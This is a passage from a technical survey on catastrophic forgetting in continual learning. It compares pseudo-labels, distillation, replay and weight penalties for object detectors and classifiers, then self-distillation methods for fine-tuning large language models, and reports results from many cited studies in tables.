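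Class-specific thresholds may work just as well as the prototype method. *Beyond Prompt Degradation* lists scores for PseDet, which sets such thresholds by clustering, much as *STAR-IOD* does. With 40 old and 40 new COCO classes, PseDet scored 43.5 and the prototype method 43.8. With 70 old and 10 new, PseDet scored higher, 44.7 to 42.9.

The prototypes also have to come from labelled objects at the end of each stage, so whoever trained the old detector must save them. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by building prototypes from the old detector's responses to the new images, and they use them in an extra loss rather than to choose labels. For each old class, they average the features of the detections assigned to it, giving confident ones more weight, and pass the average through the output layer to score all the old classes. The loss penalises changes in the ranking of those scores. For instance,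 if orange, apple and bus are all old classes, the average orange should still score higher as an apple than as a bus.

Adding this loss to ordinary pseudo-labels cut the drop on old classes from 4.9 points to 2.0. Also adding Zeng and colleagues' distillation on overlapping regions cut it to 1.3, close to the 1.1 in *Focus, Align, and Sustain*. Zeng and colleagues stored no old images.

### Pseudo-labels compared with distillation

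The clearest win for pseudo-labels is on the aerial photographs of DIOR. *STAR-IOD* reports the two techniques separately and together.

| | Old classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 | 43.9 |
| Distillation alone | 8.3 | 54.2 |
| Pseudo-labels alone | 30.4 | 57.2 |
| Both | 40.7 | 52.8 |

Distillation alone did little for the old classes, presumably because the ordinary loss still treated every unlabelled old object as background. Once pseudo-labels marked those objects, adding distillation raised the old-class score by 10.3 points and lowered the new-class score by 4.4. Pseudo-labels also raised the new-class score well above fine-tuning's. Labelled aeroplanes and ships give the detector examples of what is not a windmill, which may explain part of the gain.

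On the driving datasets, distillation did little to preserve performance on the old classes. Adding it to pseudo-labels lowered the old-class score from 46.2 to 46.1 on nuScenes and from 62.9 to 61.4 on KITTI. On KITTI it raised the new-class score from 24.6 to 30.5, even though the loss is meant to protect old knowledge. Khan and colleagues suggest that distillation was less useful on nuScenes because it covers every query, including those on background and new objects. Keeping the new detector's predictions close to those made with a running average of its own recent weights helped KITTI's old classes more, raising their score to 67.4.

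On COCO, distillation does better than pseudo-labels in some comparisons after accounting for the difference between detectors. ERD, which relies on distillation, uses a weaker detector than CL-DETR. *Focus, Align, and Sustain* gives joint-training scores of 40.2 for ERD's detector and 47.0 for Deformable DETR, which CL-DETR uses. The CL-DETR scores here are from runs without stored images.

| COCO | ERD | Gap to joint training | CL-DETR | Gap to joint training |
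|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 + 40 | 36.9 | 3.3 | 39.2 | 7.8 |
| 70 + 10 | 34.9 | 5.3 | 35.8 | 11.2 |

CL-DETR has the higher scores, but ERD comes much closer to its own detector's joint-training score. Pseudo-labels don't always leave a larger gap than ERD does. With 70 old and 10 new classes, the plain pseudo-label baseline of Zeng and colleagues scored 41.2, which is 5.8 points below CL-DETR's joint-training score, a gap about the same as ERD's.

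Pseudo-labels should work worst when the new images contain no old objects. The old detector then has nothing correct to label, so the method amounts to ordinary training with a few false boxes added. Matching the old detector's raw outputs would still constrain the new detector's responses, as LwF does when a scene classifier is trained on bird images. But a moderate number of old objects may be enough for pseudo-labels to work. On DIOR, only 23.5% of the images available in the second stage contained both old and new classes, yet pseudo-labels alone preserved 22 points more than distillation alone.

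## Long sequences of tasks, stored examples and weight penalties

When LwF adds a third task, its teacher is the network that has just learned the second, so the new targets include any damage from that round. Suppose the original scene network would have given an aircraft photograph a probability of 0.90 for beach, but learning birds lowered this to 0.85. When the network then learns aircraft, the recorded target is 0.85. The distillation loss starts at its minimum, as it did in the first round, and does nothing to restore the original 0.90.

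Small changes can therefore add up. If each of ten rounds changes the predicted class for 3% of the old test images, up to 30% of the predictions may have changed, even though every student stayed close to its teacher. Keeping the original network as a permanent teacher for scenes would stop those targets from drifting, but every added task would need its own stored copy of the network.

Later data may also contain less of what the early tasks relied on. When a detector learns horses, its training images include plenty of riders, but if aeroplanes come next, the images may include few people. Vahedifar and Zhang write that soft targets become less and less reliable when successive tasks have very different data, and they describe this as a limitation of every distillation method.

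### Adding classes in several rounds

Li and Hoiem split two of their new tasks into three parts each and added the parts one at a time. They divided VOC into transport, animals and objects, and added these to a network trained on Places365. They divided indoor scenes into large, medium and small rooms, and added these to a network trained on ImageNet. Performance on earlier tasks fell more slowly with LwF than with fine-tuning. LwF usually matched joint training on the part it had just learned, but it fell behind on the old task as they added more parts.

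LwF stayed closer to joint training in the VOC sequence. VOC images often show several kinds of object, so the researchers split the labels across three rounds and used the same images in each. Reusing the images probably made the sequence easier, because each teacher produced targets for images it had already trained on.

Shmelkov and colleagues tested detectors in the same way. They started with 15 VOC classes and added the other five either together or one at a time, with the latest detector as the teacher.

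| | 15 old classes | 5 new classes | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, five classes at once | 68.4 | 58.4 | 65.9 |
| Distillation, one class at a time | 66.0 | 51.6 | 62.4 |
| A separate detector for each new class | 70.5 | 37.8 | 62.4 |
| Joint training | 70.9 | 66.7 | 69.8 |

Learning the classes one at a time lowered scores more for the new classes than for the old ones, probably because each round had few images and labels for only one class. Forgetting does not explain the drop, since the new classes' average score rose from 48.3 right after each was learned to 51.6 at the end. The score for sheep rose from 46.8 to 57.1 while the detector was learning sofas, trains and televisions.

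The old classes lost points in sudden drops. When sheep were added, cows fell from 70.2 to 58.8, dogs from 77.0 to 67.4 and horses from 80.3 to 71.6. Cows later recovered most of the loss, but dogs and horses did not. The scoring may exaggerate these drops, since losing a few detections can lower the score by up to nine points if recall falls below one of the eleven levels the scoring uses.

A longer sequence reduced mAP much more. The researchers started with ten classes and added ten more one at a time, and overall mAP fell from 67.1 to 49.0. Adding the same ten classes at once gave 63.1. The average covers more classes after each round, so some of the fall comes from new classes that the detector never learned well. But adding sheep again caused the largest drop, from 57.3 to 49.1. If the 16 earlier classes had kept their scores and sheep had scored zero, the average would still have been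 53.9, so the earlier classes must have lost an average of at least five points in that round.

### Pseudo-labels over ten rounds

Pseudo-labels have the same weakness, since each detector labels the images for the next. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Model Forgetting Cycle in Long-Incremental 3D Object Detection*, studied detectors that find furniture and other objects in 3D scans of rooms. They describe a cycle in which training on new classes makes the detector worse at the old ones, so its pseudo-labels for those classes get worse, and training on them makes the detector worse again.

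They prove a bound for the part of the cycle that comes from changing data. Let P_u be the distribution of data in round u, g_u the gradient of that round's loss and η_u the step size, and treat each round as a single step. The loss on an earlier round i then rises by at most

Σ_u [ η_u K W(P_i, P_u) ‖g_u‖ + ½ M η_u² ‖g_u‖² ]

W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, and K and M are constants that limit how fast the gradient can change with the data and with the weights. If two rounds had the same data, their gradients would be equal and a small step would lower both losses. The further apart the data, the more the gradients can conflict. Every round also adds a term to the sum.

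The bound does not cover pseudo-labels. Qian and colleagues tracked those of SDCoT++, the strongest earlier method in most of their tests. They found that the pseudo-labels got worse each round while the method's loss on old classes rose. The next table gives final mAP on all 40 classes of the SUN RGB-D dataset, at an IoU threshold of 0.25. Joint training scored 33.3.

| | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
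|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 7.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Pseudo-labels (SDCoT++) | 22.9 | 14.3 | 8.5 |
| Pseudo-labels and randomly stored scenes | 25.2 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| Qian and colleagues' method (LDMR) | 29.1 | 25.1 | 19.4 |

Besides worse labels, shorter training may explain part of the decline from 22.9 to 8.5. The first round lasted 90 epochs and each later round lasted 15. Half of the classes got the longer training when there were three rounds, but only four classes did when there were ten.

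The comparison with stored scenes is better evidence, because it kept the schedule the same. Storing about 530 scenes with human labels, 10% of the training set, raised the score by 2.3 points over three rounds and 7.1 over ten. Human labels don't deteriorate, so they should help more in longer sequences.

LDMR also tests the detector on the stored scenes. After each fifth of a round, it checks which stored scenes have dropped in recall and then trains on those more often. It favors storing varied scenes on which the detector has shown it can improve. Storing the scenes with the lowest recall did worse than storing random ones (14.1 compared with 15.5).

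### What stored images add to distillation

Replay mixes stored examples from old tasks into training on the new task. This restores some of the old-task gradient that fine-tuning lacks, so replay is a partial form of joint training and also needs old data.

De Monte and colleagues combined replay with YOLO LwF. They stored about 5% of each dataset (800 images for VOC and 6,000 for COCO), chosen to represent the classes evenly. They ignored the stored images' incomplete labels and used the latest detector's outputs as targets instead.

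| Classes | Without stored images | With stored images | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 10 + 10 | 73.1 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| VOC, 15 + 5 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| VOC, 19 + 1 | 65.6 | 73.7 | 78.5 |
| VOC, 15, then five more singly | 43.5 | 60.7 | 78.5 |
| COCO, 40 + 40 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 37.3 |
| COCO, 40, then four groups of ten | 15.7 | 23.5 | 37.3 |

When ten VOC classes arrived together, the stored images made no difference, presumably because the new images already contained many old objects. When the classes arrived one at a time, the stored images closed about half of the gap to joint training. In that setting, halving the store to 400 images lowered the score only from 60.7 to 60.4.

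Replay raised the average old-class score over the rounds of the one-at-a-time sequence from 56.4 to 69.0, but lowered the average new-class score from 39.0 to 34.2.

Without stored images, ERD scored 46.8 in this sequence, higher than YOLO LwF. De Monte and colleagues suggest that YOLO LwF learns little from its teacher when old objects are scarce, because it gives the most weight to boxes that the teacher is confident contain an object.

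### Dark Experience Replay

In that experiment the targets for stored images still came from the latest detector, so they could drift. Dark Experience Replay (DER), from 2020, stores the network's logits with each example and uses them as permanent targets. *ProDER* (2025), a study of fault prediction in power grids, describes a variant called DER++ that also stores the correct label. The study's buffer held 363 examples, or 23.5% of the training data, a much larger share than in the detector experiments.

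*Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) gives the DER++ loss as

L = CE(new examples) + 0.5 · MSE(f(x), ẑ) + 0.5 · CE(stored examples)

CE is the ordinary classification loss, MSE is the mean squared difference, f(x) is the current logits for a stored example x, and ẑ is the logits recorded when x entered the buffer. The middle term is a distillation loss computed on real old inputs, so new images don't have to stand in for old ones. The recorded logits can still be poor targets, because examples enter the buffer during training and an early entry keeps the outputs of a network that had not finished learning the task.

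Storing a classifier's logits takes little space. A hundred logits at four bytes each take 400 bytes, compared with about 3,000 for a CIFAR image. De Monte and colleagues rejected storing the outputs of YOLOv8, which has 8,400 boxes per image, each with 64 numbers for the sides and one for every class. That is 2.2 MB per image with one class and 4.8 MB with COCO's 80.

Two tests in *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) suggest that DER++'s advantage over LwF depends on the length of the sequence. With two tasks made from CIFAR-10, LwF preserved the first task best. DER++'s accuracy on that task fell from 93.4% to 85.6%, and elastic weight consolidation, a weight penalty, was among the methods that forgot most. With ten tasks made from Tiny-ImageNet, DER++ had the best overall accuracy when the task was known. The datasets also differ, so length may not be the only reason.

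Vahedifar and Zhang divided ImageNet into 10, 20 or 50 tasks and changed nothing else. With the task known, LwF's accuracy fell from 42.6% with 10 tasks to 25.8% with 50, while that of DER++ with 200 stored images fell from 55.8% to 39.4%. DER++ led by about 13 points in both cases, so its permanent targets did not make it decline more slowly than LwF in this experiment. However, 200 images is only one for every five classes, and their version of LwF was unusually weak.

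Replay and weight penalties also seem to help most where tasks conflict. *Neural Succession* (2026) measured how incompatible the tasks were in 20 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 tasks and found that incompatibility correlated with how much forgetting a method prevented. The correlation was 0.69 for DER++ and 0.55 for a variant of elastic weight consolidation.

### Penalties on changes to the weights

A weight penalty needs neither stored examples nor a teacher's outputs. The simplest version, which Li and Hoiem tested as a baseline, adds this term to the fine-tuning loss:

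½ λ ‖w − w₀‖²

Here w is the vector of all shared parameters, and w₀ is the vector of their original values. The results fell between those of feature extraction (infinite λ) and fine-tuning (λ = 0). LwF did better than the weight penalty on both task pairs tested, Places365 with VOC and ImageNet with indoor scenes.

They attribute this to the way small weight changes add up. If a unit sums 4,096 inputs, each with a strength of 1, raising every weight by 0.01 raises its output by about 41, while raising a single weight by 0.64 raises it by only 0.64. The squared changes add up to about 0.41 in both cases, so the penalty is the same. The penalty also applies to changes in a weight whose input is always zero, even though those changes have no effect on the output for old images.

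Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), published in 2017, gives each weight its own penalty according to how much the old tasks depend on it. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, write the added term as

(λ/2) Σ_q Σ_k F_q,k (θ_k − θ*_q,k)²

The sums run over the earlier tasks q and the weights k. θ*_q,k is the value of weight k at the end of task q, and F_q,k is its importance to that task, measured as the squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's answer, averaged over the task's examples. If F is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, moving the first a given distance from its old value adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as moving the second the same distance.

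These F values are the diagonal of a larger table, the Fisher information matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights. For a small change δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on old images is approximately

½ Σ_j Σ_k F_jk δ_j δ_k

The full matrix would therefore penalise changes in the outputs, much as LwF does, but on old images. It is too large to store for a modern network, so EWC keeps only the terms where j and k are the same. Weights with no influence on the outputs can still change without penalty, but EWC doesn't account for how small changes to many weights add up. In the example with 4,096 equal inputs, every weight has the same F, so the penalty is the same whether the output changes by 41 or by 0.64.

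EWC's anchors stay fixed after each task, so its targets don't drift. However, computing F requires old-task data, so whoever trained the original network has to do it. The penalties also accumulate and can leave the network little freedom to learn. Si and Qin trained an 18-layer ResNet on 20 tasks of five ImageNet classes each. With a strong EWC penalty, the network's features barely changed and it learned later tasks poorly. LwF kept earlier tasks better than fine-tuning while still learning new ones. Replay with 300 images per class retained earlier tasks best, but required 28,500 stored images by the start of the last task. Si and Qin tested EWC as an extreme case and did not match the methods for performance, so the experiment doesn't rank the methods fairly.

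### Where penalties lose and where they win

EWC did much worse than distillation when Shmelkov and colleagues added ten VOC classes to a detector already trained on ten others. It finished with 31.6 mAP on the old classes, compared with 63.2 for distillation, avoiding only 35% of the drop that plain training caused. It was also slightly worse on the new classes, at 61.0 compared with 63.1. The researchers first checked that their implementation of EWC reproduced published results on handwritten digits, but they give detection results for only one version of the penalty.

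Missing annotations probably put EWC at a disadvantage. A weight penalty can slow the damage they cause, but distillation gives each unlabelled object a better target. Chairs, which often appear beside tables and sofas from the new classes, scored 9.1 with EWC and 45.5 with distillation, while buses scored 53.2 and 68.7.

Weight penalties work better than LwF when new inputs look nothing like the old ones, because EWC measures each weight's importance on the old data. This probably explains why penalties did so much better than LwF on van de Ven and Tolias's scrambled digits. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, also used scrambled and rotated digits, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly harder.

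Whether a weight penalty or replay works better can depend on the network. *Layers Matter* (2026) compared EWC with replay on CIFAR-100, using 500, 2,000 or 6,200 stored images. At every buffer size, replay beat EWC on ResNets but did worse than EWC on a small convolutional network. For the small network, the largest buffer took up about as much memory as EWC's anchors and importance values. Combining EWC with 500 stored images also beat replay alone with 6,200 on that network.

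### One benchmark for all three families

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, ran 19 methods, including LwF, EWC and several kinds of replay, in a single software framework. The table shows final accuracy in the class-incremental setting, where LwF is weakest. In the first column, each network saw the CIFAR-100 training images only once, so low scores reflect poor learning as well as forgetting. The other two columns use five datasets: small colour photographs, clothing, printed letters and two sets of digits. In one of these columns, the networks learned one dataset after another, and in the other they learned tasks that mixed classes from all five.

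| | CIFAR-100, one pass | One dataset at a time | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 5.3% | 26.2% | 28.7% |
| LwF | 9.2% | 39.8% | 54.9% |
| Replay (BiC) | 6.0% | 51.6% | 47.5% |
| Replay (LUCIR) | 6.5% | 66.7% | 49.5% |
| Replay (iCaRL) | 16.2% | 81.2% | 81.8% |
| Replay (ER-ACE) | 24.7% | 85.9% | 82.7% |

LwF beat EWC throughout, and the best replay methods were far ahead of both. BiC and LUCIR also store images, but they did worse than LwF in two of the three columns. LwF gained 15 points when the tasks were mixed, while EWC gained 2.5, which is less than its variation between runs. This is probably because each mixed task included images resembling those of earlier tasks, and LwF, unlike EWC, depends on that resemblance.

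Li and colleagues also compare methods by how much memory they need beyond the network itself. For a 32-layer ResNet, which has about half a million weights, LwF's copy of the old network takes roughly 2 MB. EWC stores two numbers per weight, which take roughly 4 MB. This need not grow with the number of tasks, because the separate penalties can be merged into one. A typical replay buffer of 2,000 CIFAR images takes about 6 MB.

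Unlike LwF and EWC, replay can use additional memory. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's final accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91.4% with 100 MB. At one byte per colour value, 100 MB would hold about 32,500 images, nearly two thirds of the training set, so replay at that size is close to joint training.

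## Keeping old abilities when a large pre-trained model is fine-tuned

A large language model's old task is everything it could already do, from answering exam questions to writing code. Researchers usually measure performance on it by averaging scores from several public benchmarks. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses six benchmarks, which test general knowledge (MMLU), common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), programming (HumanEval) and the ability to follow explicit instructions (IFEval).

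People who fine-tune a large pre-trained model rarely have its training data. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* that almost no developer of an open-weight model publishes its training data, because of proprietary material, licences and privacy. But anyone can run the public benchmarks on these models, so forgetting is easier to notice in them than in a downloaded image classifier.

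A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. An answer of 200 tokens therefore provides 200 soft targets. All tasks share one output layer, so there is no new layer to warm up. Old and new answers seldom conflict directly, because the prompt usually makes clear which task the user wants.

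### A penalty on divergence from the original model

The direct counterpart of LwF adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

L = L_new + β Σ_t KL(π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π₀(·|x, y_<t))

Here x is the prompt, y_<t is the part of the example answer before position t, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the original. L_new is the ordinary loss on the example answer, and β corresponds to λ in LwF. As in LwF, both terms use only new-task data. Riemer and colleagues use no temperature and put the current model first in the KL divergence, whereas LwF's distillation loss puts the old network first. The two directions give nearly equal values when π is close to π₀.

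They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices, here less than 0.5% of the model's size. Switching those matrices off restores the original model, so it can serve as the teacher without taking extra memory.

The experiment used four Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each learned one of five writing tasks, such as simplifying text or writing headlines, from 1,000 examples. The table shows averages over models, tasks and seven runs. The new-task score measures similarity to reference answers, so its points cannot be compared with benchmark points.

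| β | Points lost on old abilities | Points gained on the new task | Share of fine-tuning's loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fine-tuning) | 15.4 | 2.5 | none |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 100% |

Without the penalty, the largest model lost 20.9 points and ended up scoring lower than the smallest model did before fine-tuning. The weakest penalty did not hurt performance on the new task, but more than half of the forgetting remained. Adding one passage of public web text per training example, to replace the missing old data, reduced the drop at that setting from 8.4 points to 2.8.

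The penalty had much less effect in a translation experiment. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish-English sentence pairs. Besides general benchmarks, they tested whether the model still followed instructions about a translation, such as to make it formal, shorten it or use feminine grammatical forms.

| | General abilities | Instructions about translations |
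|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| Penalty on divergence | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Old-style examples mixed into training | 60.6 | 67.0 |

The penalty avoided only 18% of the loss in general abilities and none of the loss in the translation instructions. Scholz and colleagues explain that it constrains the model only on translation prompts, where the model has to change. LwF uses the new inputs in place of the old ones, and here they were poor substitutes. Scholz and colleagues also trained on a thousand times as many examples as Riemer and colleagues used per task, and tuned the penalty only lightly for this model.

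EWC, with importance values estimated from 10,000 public instruction examples, did far better on general abilities, but it failed on the translation instructions even when the examples included some of them. Scholz and colleagues suspect that translation training keeps changing the weights these instructions depend on and mostly doesn't change the weights the general benchmarks depend on, but they did not measure this. Mixing in examples of the instructions worked only when the test prompts had the same wording as the training prompts; with different wording, the score was 33.7.

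### Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues use distillation to teach the new task itself. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), relies on the fact that large models can pick up a task from an example in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Each training item has a prompt x and a demonstration c, a worked answer to that prompt.

1. The student, which is the model in training, sees only the prompt and writes an answer y.
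2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, sees the prompt and the demonstration, with a request to answer in its own way. It does not write anything. It reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. The loss compares the two sets of probabilities: L = Σ_t KL(π_student(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(·|x, c, y_<t)).
4. A gradient step updates the student.
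5. The teacher's weights move a small fraction α of the way towards the student's, with α between 0.01 and 0.05.

The formula follows from their derivation, but they report that reversing the direction of the divergence worked best in practice.

This might disturb the model less than fine-tuning does. For example, suppose the student has to call the right software tool, and the demonstration begins with "First", while the model would normally begin with "To".

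| Next token | Student | Target from the demonstration | Target from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 0.70 | 0 | 0.65 |
| "First" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Right tool | 0.30 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Wrong tool | 0.60 | 0 | 0.04 |

With the reversed divergence, the gradient on each token's score is again the token's probability minus its target. In fine-tuning, the gradient has size 0.90 for "First" and 0.70 for the right tool, although the opening word is only a matter of style. With the teacher's targets, the sizes are 0.05 for "First" and 0.65 for the tool, so nearly all of the gradient goes toward learning the right tool.

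SDFT and LwF both train a network to match the outputs of an earlier version of itself, but they differ in most other respects.

| | LwF | SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | frozen copy from before the new training | slowly moving average of the student |
| What the teacher sees | the same input as the student | the same input and a demonstration |
| Inputs for distillation | fixed new-task data | the student's own answers to new-task prompts |
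| Purpose of the targets | keep the old task | teach the new task |

SDFT's loss, unlike LwF's distillation loss, starts high because only the teacher is given the demonstration. The loss has no separate term for the old abilities, so how well they are preserved depends on how little the student must change to match the teacher.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a tool-use task. The model solved 42% of the problems by itself and 100% when it saw the demonstration. The teacher's outputs diverged from the original model's by 0.68 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), compared with 1.26 nats for a fine-tuned model. The 0.68 figure does not measure how far a student diverges after SDFT.

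In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that a fine-tuned model's divergence from the original, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much it forgets, with smaller divergence meaning less forgetting. This did not always hold when *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on two larger models. On one dataset, greater divergence came with more forgetting, but on another, the correlation between divergence and lost instruction-following was often negative. Each correlation was based on only six results.

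### What SDFT preserved

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the same Qwen model separately on three new skills. Its average on the six old-ability benchmarks was 65.5 before training.

| New skill | New skill before | Fine-tuning, new skill | Fine-tuning, old abilities | SDFT, new skill | SDFT, old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
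| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

On average, SDFT avoided between 92% and 99% of the loss of old abilities that fine-tuning caused, and it learned more of each new skill than fine-tuning did. After SDFT training on science, the instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 66.8, but this drop is less visible in the average because the programming score rose from 65.8 to 68.9. Fine-tuning on science lowered the instruction-following score to 35.3.

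In another experiment, one model learned all three skills in turn. With SDFT it kept each skill while learning the next, but with fine-tuning each skill began to decline as soon as training on the next one started.

None of the comparisons included an LwF-style penalty. The closest was a repair stage after fine-tuning, which used the original model as the teacher on general-purpose prompts. It recovered 56% of the points lost on old abilities after fine-tuning on science, 81% after tool use and 45% after medicine, so distillation from the original model helped, but less than SDFT did. SDFT took about four times as long as fine-tuning because the student has to generate answers during training.

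SDFT also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science questions, it scored lower than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion.

### Which part of the method matters

SDFT changes several things at once, so its results don't show which of them protects old abilities. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) varied three choices in 1,200 training runs across two models and five tasks: whether the student or the teacher writes the answers, how fast the teacher follows the student, and the direction of the KL divergence. Two of the tasks contradicted what the models knew, such as arithmetic in base nine with the base left unstated.

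They measured acquisition, the points gained on the new task, separately from retention, the change on five general benchmarks. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers changed retention by a median of less than one point. But on the contradictory tasks, acquisition was a median of eight points higher with the teacher's answers. A student's own answers stay close to its old behavior, so the new rule seldom appears in them.

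How quickly the teacher followed the student had the largest effect on learning the new task. The student usually learned more from a teacher that followed it slowly than from a frozen one, but a teacher that followed too quickly could leave the model worse at the new task than before training. The best speed depended on the task. On one of the two models, putting the student first in the KL divergence preserved about half a point more of the old performance.

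Fine-tuning learned the most in eight of the ten combinations of model and task, but with retention 3 to 21 points lower. At the same level of acquisition, most self-distillation settings retained more than fine-tuning did. Zuin and colleagues conclude that SDFT offers a better trade-off between acquisition and retention, but is not better on each measure separately.

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept SDFT's teacher but stopped training on the student's answers. Their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), instead trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities at each position of the demonstration. They tested it on tool use with four models. Each cell gives the average score on old abilities, followed by the score on the new task.

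| | Original | Fine-tuning | SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 64.4 / 34.0 | 59.7 / 60.8 | 61.7 / 55.7 | 59.7 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 62.0 / 36.1 | 57.0 / 62.9 | 60.4 / 60.8 | 57.7 / 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 / 52.6 | 64.0 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 35.1 | 64.8 / 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.6 / 55.7 | 60.8 / 62.9 | 59.1 / 63.9 | 61.2 / 65.0 |

GCD learned the most in every row but preserved less than one point more than fine-tuning did. Soft targets from a well-informed teacher were apparently not enough to prevent forgetting. This is compatible with the result of Zuin and colleagues, because they compared two kinds of text that the model itself had written, while GCD trains on text from someone else. Perhaps retention depends on training on the model's own writing, whether or not the model could see the demonstration as it wrote. No experiment here tests that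 directly, and SDFT's better retention in the table is partly due to how much less it learned.

### A theory of sparse updates

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why self-distillation might cause less forgetting. It models reasoning as a walk through a graph of intermediate statements, grouped into clusters so that moves within a cluster are routine and the hard steps are those between clusters. The teacher gets a hint that lists only the hard steps. Self-distillation changes the student's probabilities only at the points where those steps begin, whereas fine-tuning on a full worked path changes them at every point along it.

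They prove that, with high probability, later self-distillation never makes a hard step learned for an earlier task less likely. Fine-tuning shrinks the probability of old paths that conflict with the new ones towards zero. If an old task has ten equally likely correct paths and six conflict with the new task, its success rate falls towards at most 40% of what it was.

The proof assumes that related tasks never need different hard steps from the same point, which rules out the conflicts most likely to damage self-distillation. The hints are much sparser than SDFT's full demonstrations. Self-distillation also leaves the original model's mistakes in routine steps uncorrected, while fine-tuning can remove them.

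Uemura and Suzuki then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on algebra followed by probability. The model kept its algebra ability with self-distillation but not with fine-tuning. However, they designed each hint to change the teacher's predictions at a single wrong step, and capped the change at 0.1 nats. The experiment supports the claim that small, local updates preserve old abilities, but an ordinary demonstration may not produce such updates.

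### Where self-distillation loses abilities

In the tool-use experiment by Zhu and colleagues, SDFT lowered the instruction-following score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 40.8 to 17.1, while fine-tuning lowered it only to 33.1. SDFT also made Llama worse at the new task than it had been before training.

SDFT also did poorly on recent news. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 1.5% to only 10.3%, compared with 36.8% for fine-tuning, yet the model's instruction-following score fell further, to 35.1 instead of fine-tuning's 43.4. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weak learning to the student's early answers, which are mostly wrong when it knows nothing about the subject, so the teacher's feedback is on bad text. A weak LwF-style penalty made little difference to how well the model learned the news, and stronger ones lowered accuracy well below fine-tuning's. Zhu and colleagues did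 not report how well the penalty preserved old abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues had more success with new facts. Their model correctly answered 89% of questions about natural disasters in 2025 after SDFT, and 80% after fine-tuning. But their teacher received the source article as well as the answer, and they tuned the training settings separately for each method, which Zhu and colleagues did not.

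Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that a model trained with SDPO, a close relative of SDFT whose teacher receives feedback on the student's attempts, can lose earlier skills over a longer sequence of tasks. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With a frozen teacher, its mathematics score rose from 32.7% to 56.4% but fell back to 34.4% by the end. Its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. With a fast-moving teacher, training collapsed during the third stage. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards whole answers, learned less at first but finished above the original model in every category. Both methods train on the model's own answers, so doing this does not by itself prevent forgetting.

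Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that a teacher can harm its student when it has information the student lacks. Models that reason at length often write words such as "wait" or "maybe" before they correct a mistake. One 7-billion-parameter model averaged 182.5 such words per answer without seeing a solution, but only 8.8 when it saw a full one. A student trained on such a teacher learns to sound as confident, even though it doesn't see the solution. After SDPO with full solutions, the model's score on a hard mathematics contest fell by about 40%.

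Training on correct answers did not prevent this. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written while seeing the solution, its contest score fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they used 800 correct answers it had written without seeing the solution, the score was 51.0%.

The harm depends on how much information the teacher gets. When Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from the solutions and left only the final write-up, the model used 159.8 of these words per answer, close to its normal number, and SDPO did less damage. This may explain why SDFT worked for Shenfeld and colleagues on another reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, since their medical demonstrations contained no reasoning. SDFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% and shortened the average answer from 4,612 to 4,180 tokens, whereas fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 23.5% and shortened the average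 answer to 3,273 tokens.
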